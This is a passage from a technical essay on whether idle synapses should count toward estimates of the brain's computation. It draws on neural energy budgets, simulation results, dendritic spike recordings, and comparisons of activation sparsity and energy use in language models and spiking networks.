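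The next step for GPU simulations is larger clusters. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a way to build NEST networks on machines capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. Senk and colleagues name one such machine, JUPITER in Germany, as a target for future microcircuit runs.

### Getting the same results with less work

These measurements are for particular models on particular machines, and the least computation that would give the same results can be much smaller. For example, researchers judge a simulation of the microcircuit by the statistics of its spikes. Senk and colleagues note that the measured correlations between neurons stay the same if every weight is replaced by the average for its population. A mean-field theory, which uses equations for whole populations instead of individual neurons and synapses, predicts the average activity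 and its fluctuations. So far, only direct simulation gives the full distributions. But a billion synaptic events or neuron updates per second is far more work than necessary for someone who needs only the averages.

Doing a brain's tasks could also take more computation than these simulations suggest. The microcircuit, the fly model and CerebroSim all have fixed weights, so none of them can learn, and Senk and colleagues expect learning to make any such model more computationally demanding. NEST's faster-than-real-time run shows that one computer can reproduce the firing statistics of a square millimetre of cortex without processing its idle synapses, but firing statistics can't show whether skipping those synapses would preserve a memory.

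## What the brain's energy use says about idle synapses

Simulations show how much computation a computer needs to model idle synapses, while energy budgets show how much energy the brain uses on them. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so natural selection should have favoured brains that waste little. If nearly all of that energy went to spikes and their effects, idle synapses would probably be doing little work, and event-driven accounting would match how the brain uses energy. If idle synapses used much of it, they might be doing something that a model should include.

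We can't choose between event-driven and time-stepped accounting from the energy use of a resting brain, because its neurons keep firing. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, notes that a mental task often adds less than 5% to the brain's energy consumption. He also cites estimates that signalling triggered by spikes uses 60% to 80% of the total, but advises caution about their basis. The useful distinction is between energy use that rises with the number of spikes and energy the brain would use without any spikes.

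### Counting ions

Most energy budgets for the brain start with the sodium that enters neurons. Sodium ions enter when a neuron spikes and when neurotransmitter opens channels in its membrane, and they leak in slowly at rest. A pump in the membrane pushes them out again, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for every three ions. A researcher who knows a neuron's size and currents can therefore estimate how much ATP each process uses.

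*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how rodent grey matter uses energy for signalling. It assigns 47% to spikes, 34% to the effects of the neurotransmitter glutamate on receiving cells, 13% to resting potentials and 3% to recycling glutamate. Everything except the resting potentials, about 87% of the total, depends on spikes, as one would expect from event-driven accounting.

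Their figure for spikes relied on an old measurement from the squid's giant axon, where four times as much sodium enters as a spike needs. Later recordings from mammals found an excess of only 24%. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the calculation and cut the share for spikes to 21%. The share for receptors on the receiving cells rose to 50%, and the share for resting potentials rose to 20%. The total share that depends on spikes fell only to 80%, because the receptors also use energy when spikes arrive. A later review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, accepts the correction and adds that earlier budgets may have underestimated the energy for recycling vesicles, which also depends on spikes.

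These percentages leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and moving materials around the cell. Howarth and colleagues assume housekeeping takes a quarter of all the energy, but cite estimates of up to a half. If it takes a quarter, 60% of the total energy use depends on spikes.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, reached a very different split for the human neocortex. He started from its measured glucose consumption and subtracted the amount used for everything except spikes.

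| Quantity | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Total for the neocortex | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Used by the sodium pump (about half) | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Used by the pump to maintain resting potentials | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Left for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause | 3.9 × 10^20 |

He scaled up the rodent figures because human neurons are larger, and estimated that reversing the ion flows from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules. Dividing the figure in the last row by 1.9 × 10^10 neurons gives the average rate of 0.16 Hz that many estimates of the brain's computation cite. In this budget, spikes and their effects account for only about 13% of the cortex's energy. Maintaining resting potentials takes 28% in neurons and 10% in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and most of the rest is unrelated to signalling.

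The 13% is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pump used 40% of the energy instead of half, almost nothing would be left for spikes, and the firing rate would drop to 0.02 Hz. If it used 60%, the rate would be 0.30 Hz. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once, all in ways that allow more spikes, he got 0.94 Hz. The scaling from rodents is also uncertain. MIT News reports that human brain tissue has far fewer ion channels than expected from the size of its neurons, so maintaining a resting potential could take less energy than Lennie assumed.

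### The split depends on the firing rate

The rodent and human budgets differ largely because they assume different firing rates. Attwell and Laughlin used 4 Hz, as did Howarth and colleagues. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* quotes Attwell and Laughlin's calculation, in which each spike uses 7.1 × 10^8 ATP molecules and resting potentials use about 4.4 × 10^8 a second per neuron. Spikes and resting potentials therefore use equal amounts of energy at 0.62 Hz. The table shows the spike-dependent share recalculated at other rates, with the energy per spike and the other energy uses held fixed.

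| Mean firing rate | Attwell and Laughlin, signalling only | Howarth and colleagues, signalling only | Howarth and colleagues, with housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Hz | 87% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 Hz | 62% | 50% | 27% |
| 0.16 Hz | 21% | 14% | 6% |

This makes it hard to support event-driven accounting with the brain's energy use. Event-driven accounting gives a much lower total only if neurons fire rarely, but if they do, most of the brain's energy doesn't go to spikes. Someone who cites Lennie for a low firing rate therefore can't also say that the brain spends most of its energy on events.

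Measurements of the whole brain suggest that spikes use a larger share of its energy than Lennie's budget gives them. *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden* (Pulido and Ryan, 2021) cites studies in which fuel consumption fell two- to threefold when electrical activity almost stopped. That would mean activity accounts for half to two-thirds of the energy, unless silencing neurons also reduces their upkeep. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) reports a finding by Hyder and colleagues that signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else. But *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl and colleagues, 2016) puts the non-signalling share at around 45%, based on experiments that blocked the sodium pump. Estimates of the share that doesn't depend on spikes therefore range from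 about a fifth to almost nine-tenths.

### What an idle synapse uses

Energy budgets for whole neurons don't show how much energy the synapses use. Pulido and Ryan measured this in nerve terminals, the sending side of synapses, in cultured rat hippocampal neurons. They blocked all spikes with a toxin, removed the glucose, and used a light-emitting sensor to track how fast the terminals used up their ATP. Each idle terminal used about 3,100 ATP molecules a second.

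Blocking the sodium pump made no measurable difference to energy use. Acidity lets vesicles fill with neurotransmitter, and blocking the pumps that maintain it cut energy use by 44%. Protons constantly leak out of full vesicles, and the pumps return them. The leak was the same in terminals that released neurotransmitter when stimulated and in those that didn't, and it continued when the researchers disabled release.

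Lennie's figures let us compare this with the energy that spikes use. A spike uses a total of about 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules and reaches 17,500 synapses, an average of about 137,000 molecules per synaptic event.

| Use of energy | ATP molecules per second, per synapse |
|---|---|
| Idle nerve terminal | 3,100 |
| Spikes at 0.16 Hz | 22,000 |
| Spikes at 1 Hz | 137,000 |
| The neuron's resting potential, divided among its synapses | 49,000 |

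Even at Lennie's low firing rate, spikes use about seven times as much energy as idle terminals do. Idle terminals would account for about 2% of the human neocortex's total energy use. This estimate combines data from rat cells in a dish with estimates for living people, and it omits the receiving side of the synapse, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But it suggests that most of the energy the brain uses between spikes goes to maintaining whole cells, and relatively little to activity inside terminals.

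### Upkeep, storage or computation

If holding a resting potential is upkeep, a model can ignore that work and represent the potential, which makes the next spike possible, with a constant. The cerebellum offers some support for this reading. Howarth and colleagues estimate that its granule cells use 71% of their signalling energy on resting potentials, although each receives only about four excitatory inputs. The energy goes to maintaining an axon about 4.5 mm long. The vesicle leak also looks like upkeep, and Pulido and Ryan suggest that it is a tradeoff for being able to refill vesicles quickly.

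Some of the energy may go to storage, since a synapse's weight is lost if the synapse decays. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) splits the roughly 40% of the brain's energy that goes to housekeeping and resting potentials into 4% for a true baseline and 36% for "memory maintenance", meaning keeping learned synapses alive and stable. The split is an estimate, not a measurement, and comes from a model in which maintenance energy grows with the total strength of a neuron's synapses. If the estimate is right, a computer would need memory, but no arithmetic, to match what the 36% does. Ordinary memory chips also use power to rewrite their contents many times a second, and FLOP counts don't include that rewriting.

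Part of the resting energy arguably counts as computation. Maintaining a resting potential takes energy because the membrane leaks, and the same leak makes the effects of old input fade. This fading helps determine whether two inputs arrived close enough together to trigger a spike. A leakier membrane responds faster and uses more energy. But a program can account for the leak by updating neurons, without visiting idle synapses.

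### Energy per event and per step

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10^14 synaptic events a second gives 2 × 10^-13 joules per event, while dividing it by 10^17 synapse updates a second gives 2 × 10^-16 joules per update. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature.

| Count | Joules available for each | Multiple of the minimum for one bit |
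|---|---|---|
| 10^14 events per second | 2 × 10^-13 | about 70 million |
| 10^17 updates per second | 2 × 10^-16 | about 70,000 |

The brain would therefore have enough energy for either count, even if every update erased a thousand bits. Carlsmith uses the same principle to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. At one erased bit per FLOP, 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He thinks the brain's tasks probably don't need more computation than such bounds allow, though he doesn't consider the method airtight. With 10^14 synapses, the bound would rule out a time-stepped count only if the steps were shorter than about 15 nanoseconds.

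An idle synapse doesn't get an equal share of the brain's 20 watts, so a stricter test counts only the energy its terminal uses, which is 3,100 ATP molecules a second, or about three per millisecond. Karbowski (2021), in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, gives the energy of one ATP molecule as about 20 kT, where kT is the typical energy of random molecular motion. Three molecules therefore supply enough energy to erase about 90 bits at the theoretical minimum of 0.7 kT per bit. That is enough for a simple update every millisecond, but it doesn't show that the terminal makes one. Real synapses also use far more energy per bit than the minimum. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the energy needed to send one bit through a chemical synapse at about 100,000 kT.

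### Spikes that stay in the dendrites

All these budgets leave out the spikes that dendrites produce on their own. In *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*, Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017) found that these spikes are common. Ordinary electrodes puncture a dendrite and kill it when the animal moves, so the researchers instead left bundles of four fine wires in the cortex of nine rats. Occasionally the brain's immune response sealed a dendrite against the tips, and they could record its voltage from outside the dendrite for hours or days.

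The researchers got 25 such recordings from 194 bundles. The dendrites spiked about five times as often as the cell bodies of nearby neurons during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the rats explored. The sample is small, and the researchers had to infer that the signals came from dendrites, partly from the shape of the spikes. The recordings stayed stable for long periods, so injury probably doesn't explain the high rates.

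A dendritic spike is an event inside the neuron, and it produces no synaptic events unless the cell body fires too. Suppose each of 10^11 neurons has 100 stretches of dendrite that spike independently at 10 Hz, ten times the cell body's rate of 1 Hz. That makes 10^14 dendritic spikes a second, about as many as the synaptic events. Including them doubles the event count to about 2 × 10^14 a second, which is 1/500 of the 10^17 updates a second in a time-stepped count.

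Dendritic spikes also use energy. Lennie assigns 6% of a spike's energy to its spread through the dendrites. If every stretch of dendrite spiked ten times for each spike in the cell body, the total energy per cell-body spike would rise by about half. The sustainable firing rate would then fall from 0.16 Hz to about 0.1 Hz, and the brain would have fewer synaptic events.

Another of Moore and colleagues' results gives more support to regular updates. They found that the dendrites' voltage also rose and fell without spikes, and that these swings were always larger than the spikes themselves. They take this as a sign that dendrites use a partly analogue code. If so, a model might have to follow each dendrite's voltage continuously. That would add about as much computation as updating 100 dendritic subunits per neuron every millisecond, but the model could still skip idle synapses.

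### Cheap for the brain, expensive to simulate

Even the energy that depends on spikes is a poor measure of arithmetic. Levy and Calvert (2021), cited in *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines* (2024), reported that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex. Communication includes sending spikes and releasing neurotransmitter. A FLOP count includes only the arithmetic done when a signal arrives, so most of the energy that depends on spikes goes to communication, which neither accounting method measures.

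A process can also use little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate. *Information thermodynamics* estimates that the chemistry of learning uses only 4% to 11% as much energy as synaptic transmission when firing rates are low. Yet a voltage-based learning rule could take 10^17 FLOP/s to simulate, a thousand times as much as transmission at one FLOP per event. Low energy use therefore doesn't show that a model can leave a process out.

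Markram's estimate for simulating the brain's molecules in real time, 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, is an extreme case. It is about 60 million times more than the brain's 20 watts could power, even if each FLOP used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The simulation has to calculate every step of the molecules' movements and collisions, which happen in the brain without any calculation.

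## Whether inactive connections are free in artificial networks and chips

Inactive connections still require computation in most artificial neural networks. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. This is the same sum as a neuron's synaptic input, except that the inputs can be any number, not only 0 or 1. A computer finds all the outputs together by multiplying a matrix of weights by the list of inputs. The standard method, called dense, multiplies every weight by its input, even when the input is zero.

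Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and only 1% of the inputs are nonzero. A dense program does 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6 multiply-adds, and 990,000 of them add zero. A program that handles only the 10 nonzero inputs does 10 × 1,000 = 10^4 multiply-adds and gets the same outputs. One pass through the network corresponds to a time step in a brain simulation, so the dense program's arithmetic matches a time-stepped count and the other program's matches an event-driven one.

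### Zeros in language models

Much of a language model's arithmetic takes place in feed-forward layers, where each unit produces a number called an activation. If the units are threshold units (ReLUs), most activations are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 93% were zero in Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training, although the training was not designed to produce zeros.

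Many recent models have replaced the ReLU with smoother functions that improve performance slightly. These functions give small nonzero outputs where a ReLU would give zero, so an event-driven count saves nothing unless someone decides which small values to ignore. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) tests how many activations a model can lose while keeping 99% of its accuracy. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) report in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* that one 8-billion-parameter model could lose at most 40%. With further training to encourage zeros, they reached about 90%, and prediction error rose by less than 1%.

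Even then, a program has to find the zeros before it can skip anything. The usual feed-forward layer has three weight matrices of equal size. The first produces a "gate", and a zero in the gate makes the matching parts of the other two matrices irrelevant. But the layer's own input has few zeros, so the program must compute the first matrix in full. If s is the fraction of zeros in the gate, the arithmetic falls by a factor of

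3 / (3 − 2s)

which is 2.5 at 90% zeros and can never exceed 3. Spiking networks don't have this limit, because the program already knows which neurons have spiked when it starts adding up the inputs to the next ones.

Several groups have measured how much time such zeros save. You, Wu and colleagues (*Spark Transformer*, 2025) built a model that uses 8% of its feed-forward units for each token and limits how much earlier text it attends to. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026) trained models with over 99% zeros. Lomeli and colleagues also tried a smaller gate, which raises the limit of 3.

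| Model | Feed-forward units active | Reduction in arithmetic | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 8% | 2.5 times, whole model | up to 1.79 times on a CPU, 1.40 on a GPU |
| Lomeli and colleagues, ordinary gate | 10% | 2.5 times, feed-forward layers | 2.06 times on a GPU, feed-forward layers |
| Lomeli and colleagues, smaller gate | 10% | about 6 times, feed-forward layers | 3.31 times on a GPU, feed-forward layers |
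| Cetin and colleagues | under 1% | nearly 3 times, feed-forward layers | 1.17 to 1.21 times on GPUs, whole model |

In the last row, the measured speedup is much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic would suggest. If feed-forward layers did two-thirds of the model's arithmetic, cutting their work to a third would make the whole model 1.8 times as fast, provided that running time were proportional to arithmetic. The models ran only about a fifth faster, even with specially written software and fewer than one unit in a hundred active.

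### Why time falls less than arithmetic

GPUs have circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, much faster than they can handle them one by one. Zeros fall in irregular places, so a program that skips them has to record where the other values are and fetch the matching weights from scattered parts of memory. It also loses much of the benefit of the block circuits. Cetin and colleagues note that the standard software for sparse matrices is often slower than the dense version, despite doing much less arithmetic. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) points out that packing the nonzero values together also takes time.

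Skipping works better when memory limits the machine's speed. A model writing a single piece of text has to read nearly all its weights for every token, and does only about one FLOP for each byte it reads. A zero input then saves time because the program doesn't need to fetch the weights it would have multiplied. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*, set roughly the smaller half of the inputs to zero at each weight matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then wrote text 1.37 times as fast on an A100 GPU and 1.70 times as fast on an RTX A6000, whose memory is slower. On the A100, the sparse program had about 2 ms of overhead per token, and a token took only about 10 ms without skipping.

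Most of that advantage disappears when a machine handles many texts at once. Companies that run language models batch texts this way because one reading of the weights can serve the whole batch. In Lee and colleagues' tests, raising the batch from one text to 64 multiplied the total output by 22 to 25. But each text has zeros in different places, and the machine must read a weight if any text in the batch needs it. One text needed 52% of the weights, four together needed 92%, and 16 needed 99.7%. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) also found that sparsity declines as batches grow, though the early layers of some models stayed sparse enough to be worth exploiting.

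A network with sparser activity could process more inputs at once before it needed most of its connections. If a simulated brain's neurons fire at an average of 1 Hz, 0.1% of them spike in each one-millisecond step. Sixteen copies of that brain, each receiving different input and spiking independently of the others, would together need the outgoing synapses of only about 1.6% of the neurons in each step. With 1,000 copies, the figure would be 63%.

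### Mixture-of-experts models

AI developers already use a form of event-driven accounting for mixture-of-experts models, a common design. These models split their feed-forward layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Lomeli and colleagues tested a model that uses two of its eight experts at a time, so three-quarters of the expert weights are unused for any given token. Developers count roughly two FLOPs per active parameter per token, which excludes the experts that the router doesn't pick.

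This form of sparsity suits GPUs because whole blocks are either on or off, and the arithmetic inside an active block is dense. *SVDP* (2026) reports that it works better than skipping individual units when a machine processes large batches. The idle experts still take up memory, as idle synapses would.

The active-parameter count is event-driven only down to the level of the expert. Lomeli and colleagues brought 89% of the activations inside the chosen experts to zero and lost less quality than when they used one expert per token instead of two. The usual count still treats all those zeros as active. What counts as "active" therefore depends on the size of the unit that the machine can skip, so the count doesn't measure how many operations the task needs.

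### Synaptic operations

Researchers who build spiking networks for practical tasks count synaptic operations, usually one for each spike that passes through each connection. Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroBench*, a set of shared tests for brain-inspired computing, extended the measure to ordinary networks and split it in two:

- **Dense operations** include every connection at every pass, even if the activation or the weight is zero. This is the work of hardware that cannot skip zeros.
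- **Effective operations** include only connections where both the activation and the weight are nonzero. They are multiply-accumulates (MACs) if the activation can take many values, and accumulates (ACs), which are plain additions, if it is a spike.

Dense operations correspond to time-stepped accounting of synapses, and effective operations correspond to event-driven accounting. Neither count includes the work of updating neurons, a limitation that Yik and colleagues acknowledge.

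The share of activations that are zero doesn't reliably predict the number of effective operations. In a network that detects cars and pedestrians, 63% of activations were zero, but effective operations were still 87% of the dense total. One reason is that the network rescales many activations before multiplying them by weights, which turns zeros into nonzero numbers.

In another test, networks had to recognise a spoken word in a one-second recording. The ordinary network processed the whole second in one pass, while the spiking network took 200 steps of 5 ms.

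| | Ordinary network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first 100 words | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| Dense operations per pass or step | 2.59 × 10^7 | 3.39 × 10^6 |
| Effective operations per pass or step | 7.85 × 10^6 MACs | 3.65 × 10^5 ACs |
| Effective operations per recording | 7.85 × 10^6 MACs | 7.3 × 10^7 ACs |

Per step, the spiking network seems to need about a twentieth as many operations as the ordinary network. Over the whole recording it needs nine times as many, which exceeds the ordinary network's dense total, because repeating the calculation 200 times adds more operations than skipping zeros saves. Yik and colleagues point out that the comparison would change for a device that listens all the time. The spiking network updates its answer every 5 ms, and the ordinary network would do more operations than the spiking one if it had to run afresh more than nine times a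 second.

Spiking networks need fewer operations than ordinary ones when both run equally often. An ordinary and a spiking network each ran 250 times a second to predict a monkey's finger movements from recordings of its brain, and they were equally accurate. The ordinary network needed 3,836 effective multiply-accumulate operations per pass, while the spiking network needed 276 accumulate operations, which involve no multiplication.

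### The dispute over energy

Many papers on spiking networks convert these counts directly into energy. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) uses typical values of 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate and 0.9 picojoules for an addition. At these values, a spiking network uses less energy if it does fewer than 5.1 additions for each multiply-accumulate in the ordinary network. By the same estimate, the ordinary networks in the comparison used 1.8 to 12.6 times as much energy as the spiking ones. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (Lemaire, Novac and colleagues, 2022) found spiking networks 6 to 8 times more efficient on three types of data.

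Critics object that arithmetic uses only a small part of a chip's energy. Each operation also needs data from memory. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* describes a rule that assigns four memory accesses to a multiply-accumulate and three to an addition, so replacing a multiply-accumulate with an addition saves only a quarter of the accesses. (That 2025 paper also lists neuron updates among NeuroBench's measures, so the benchmark seems to have closed the gap that Yik and colleagues described.) *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) compared operation-based estimates with detailed models of two chip designs and found large differences. Some papers now give the operation count with a warning. *TONUS* (2025), for example, says that a proper power estimate would have to include more than operations.

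In *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?*, Dampfhoffer, Mesquida and colleagues (2022) compared spiking networks with ordinary networks on efficient hardware that skips zeros and reuses data, counting the energy used by memory. Spiking networks could compete on energy only if each synapse carried at most 0.15 to 1.38 spikes per answer, depending on the ordinary network's hardware. Networks with the simplest integrate-and-fire neurons used less energy than those with leaky neurons or synapses whose effects fade gradually.

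In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) made the comparison more systematic by pairing each spiking network with an ordinary one of the same shape and the matching number of bits. A neuron that can spike at most once in each of T steps can send T + 1 different spike counts, from 0 to T. An ordinary network can send the same information in one pass as a number of log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, so seven steps correspond to three bits. *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?* argues similarly that time steps play the same role as bits, and proposes a "bit budget" to replace synaptic operations.

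If arithmetic were all that mattered, and each neuron had many inputs, the spiking network would use less energy when

T × spike rate < k × (fraction of nonzero activations in the ordinary network)

where the spike rate is the chance of a spike in one step, and k is the energy of a multiply-accumulate divided by that of an addition. The left side is the number of spikes per synapse per answer. With k = 5.1 and an ordinary network that skips nothing, the limit is 5.1 spikes. If four-fifths of the ordinary network's activations are zero and its hardware skips them, the limit drops to about one.

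Yan and colleagues then added the energy for reading weights, moving spikes between parts of the chip, and reading and writing each neuron's membrane potential at every step. For neurons with 4,096 inputs on a typical spiking chip, the break-even points were:

| Time steps | Weight precision | Break-even spike rate per step | Spikes per synapse per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 29.7% | 0.30 |
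| 2 | 8 bits | 12.3% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 bits | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 bits | 5.7% | 0.29 |

The last column, the product of the first and third, hardly changes. The advantage disappears at about 0.25 to 0.3 spikes per synapse, which is within Dampfhoffer and colleagues' range and far below the limit of about five that would apply if only arithmetic counted.

They also recorded the activity of real networks and entered it into their energy model. On a standard set of small images, a spiking version of the VGG16 network running for three time steps used 0.99 times the energy of its non-spiking counterpart. With four steps it used 1.03 times as much, and with five, 1.41 times. Three steps, the only one of these settings that saved energy, gave 82% accuracy, compared with 92% for five. On a harder set of images, the spiking network used more energy than its counterpart at every number of steps tested.

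*Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026), a later reply, is more favorable to spiking networks. Kranzlmüller and colleagues argue that networks of the same size may differ in what they can represent. They compared energy use at equal theoretical capacity, measured by the number of regions into which a network can divide its possible inputs, and concluded that ordinary networks are more efficient only in specific conditions. But these capacities are upper limits, and in their tests on random networks, the ordinary network's actual number of regions grew much faster with width than the spiking network's. Their model also assumes that ordinary networks do not skip zeros. Dampfhoffer's and Yan's results seem to be a better guide to current digital chips.

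### Would a brain be sparse enough?

At a firing rate of 1 Hz, a brain that took 100 ms to recognise an image would deliver 0.1 spikes per synapse, which is below all these thresholds. This suggests event-driven hardware would suit a network with the brain's level of activity better than it suits most spiking networks engineers have built.

However, neuron updates matter much more at such low rates. In Yan and colleagues' five-step case, a neuron at the break-even point receives about 230 spikes per step, so one update of its membrane potential adds little computation. Under the mixed count, a simple neuron with 1,000 synapses at 1 Hz takes 600 FLOPs over 100 ms, and only 100 of them are for spikes. A unit with 1,000 inputs in an ordinary network takes 2,000 FLOPs for a dense pass, or 400 if it skips the 80% of inputs that are zero. The spiking neuron therefore takes more FLOPs than the unit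 that skips zeros, although it would take fewer than either version if only synaptic operations were counted.

### What a dense machine would need

An event-driven estimate understates the nominal capacity needed to run a brain-like network on hardware that cannot skip zeros. If neurons fire at 1 Hz on average and the network runs in millisecond steps, the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 1,000 (10^14 instead of 10^17).

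A dense machine would need far more than 10^17 multiply-adds per second. A dense matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, whether or not a synapse connects them. With 86 billion neurons, that is 7.4 × 10^21 entries, or 7.4 × 10^24 multiply-adds per second in millisecond steps. Grouping neurons that share many connections into blocks would reduce this, but the time-stepped total of 10^17 already assumes that the program skips every pair without a synapse. To skip those pairs, the program has to keep lists of connections and read scattered memory, which is most of what it needs to skip silent synapses too. It is therefore hard to think of a sensible machine that would naturally perform 10^17 multiply-adds per second.

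How much zeros slow a network also depends on the machine running it. Lee and colleagues got different speedups on two GPUs using the same method of skipping zeros, and chips like Loihi 2, which ran the fly brain simulation, do work roughly in proportion to the number of spikes. This fits Carlsmith's view that operations on zeros are an engineering problem. Engineers have solved it only in part, since Cetin and colleagues' models ran only about 20% faster with 99% zeros.

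A network designed for dense hardware can avoid much of the extra computation by having fewer zeros. The ordinary network in the spoken-word test did 2.59 × 10^7 dense operations per recording. Running the spiking network densely would have taken 6.8 × 10^8, or 26 times as many, and the spiking network was less accurate. If a brain's task depended only on firing rates over 100 ms, a network could send one graded number per neuron every 100 ms and run ten dense passes a second. With 10^14 connections, that would be 10^15 multiply-adds per second, which is ten times the number of synaptic events instead of a thousand times. Nobody knows whether such a network would need as many connections as the brain has.

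Comparisons between brains and AI systems can also mix the two kinds of accounting. The FLOP figures developers give for AI models normally include multiplications by zero, whereas an event-driven estimate of the brain leaves them out. For a feed-forward layer with an ordinary gate and 90% zeros, leaving them out of the AI figure too would lower it by a factor of 2.5. This correction is small compared with the hundredfold range Carlsmith allows for the FLOPs per synaptic event.
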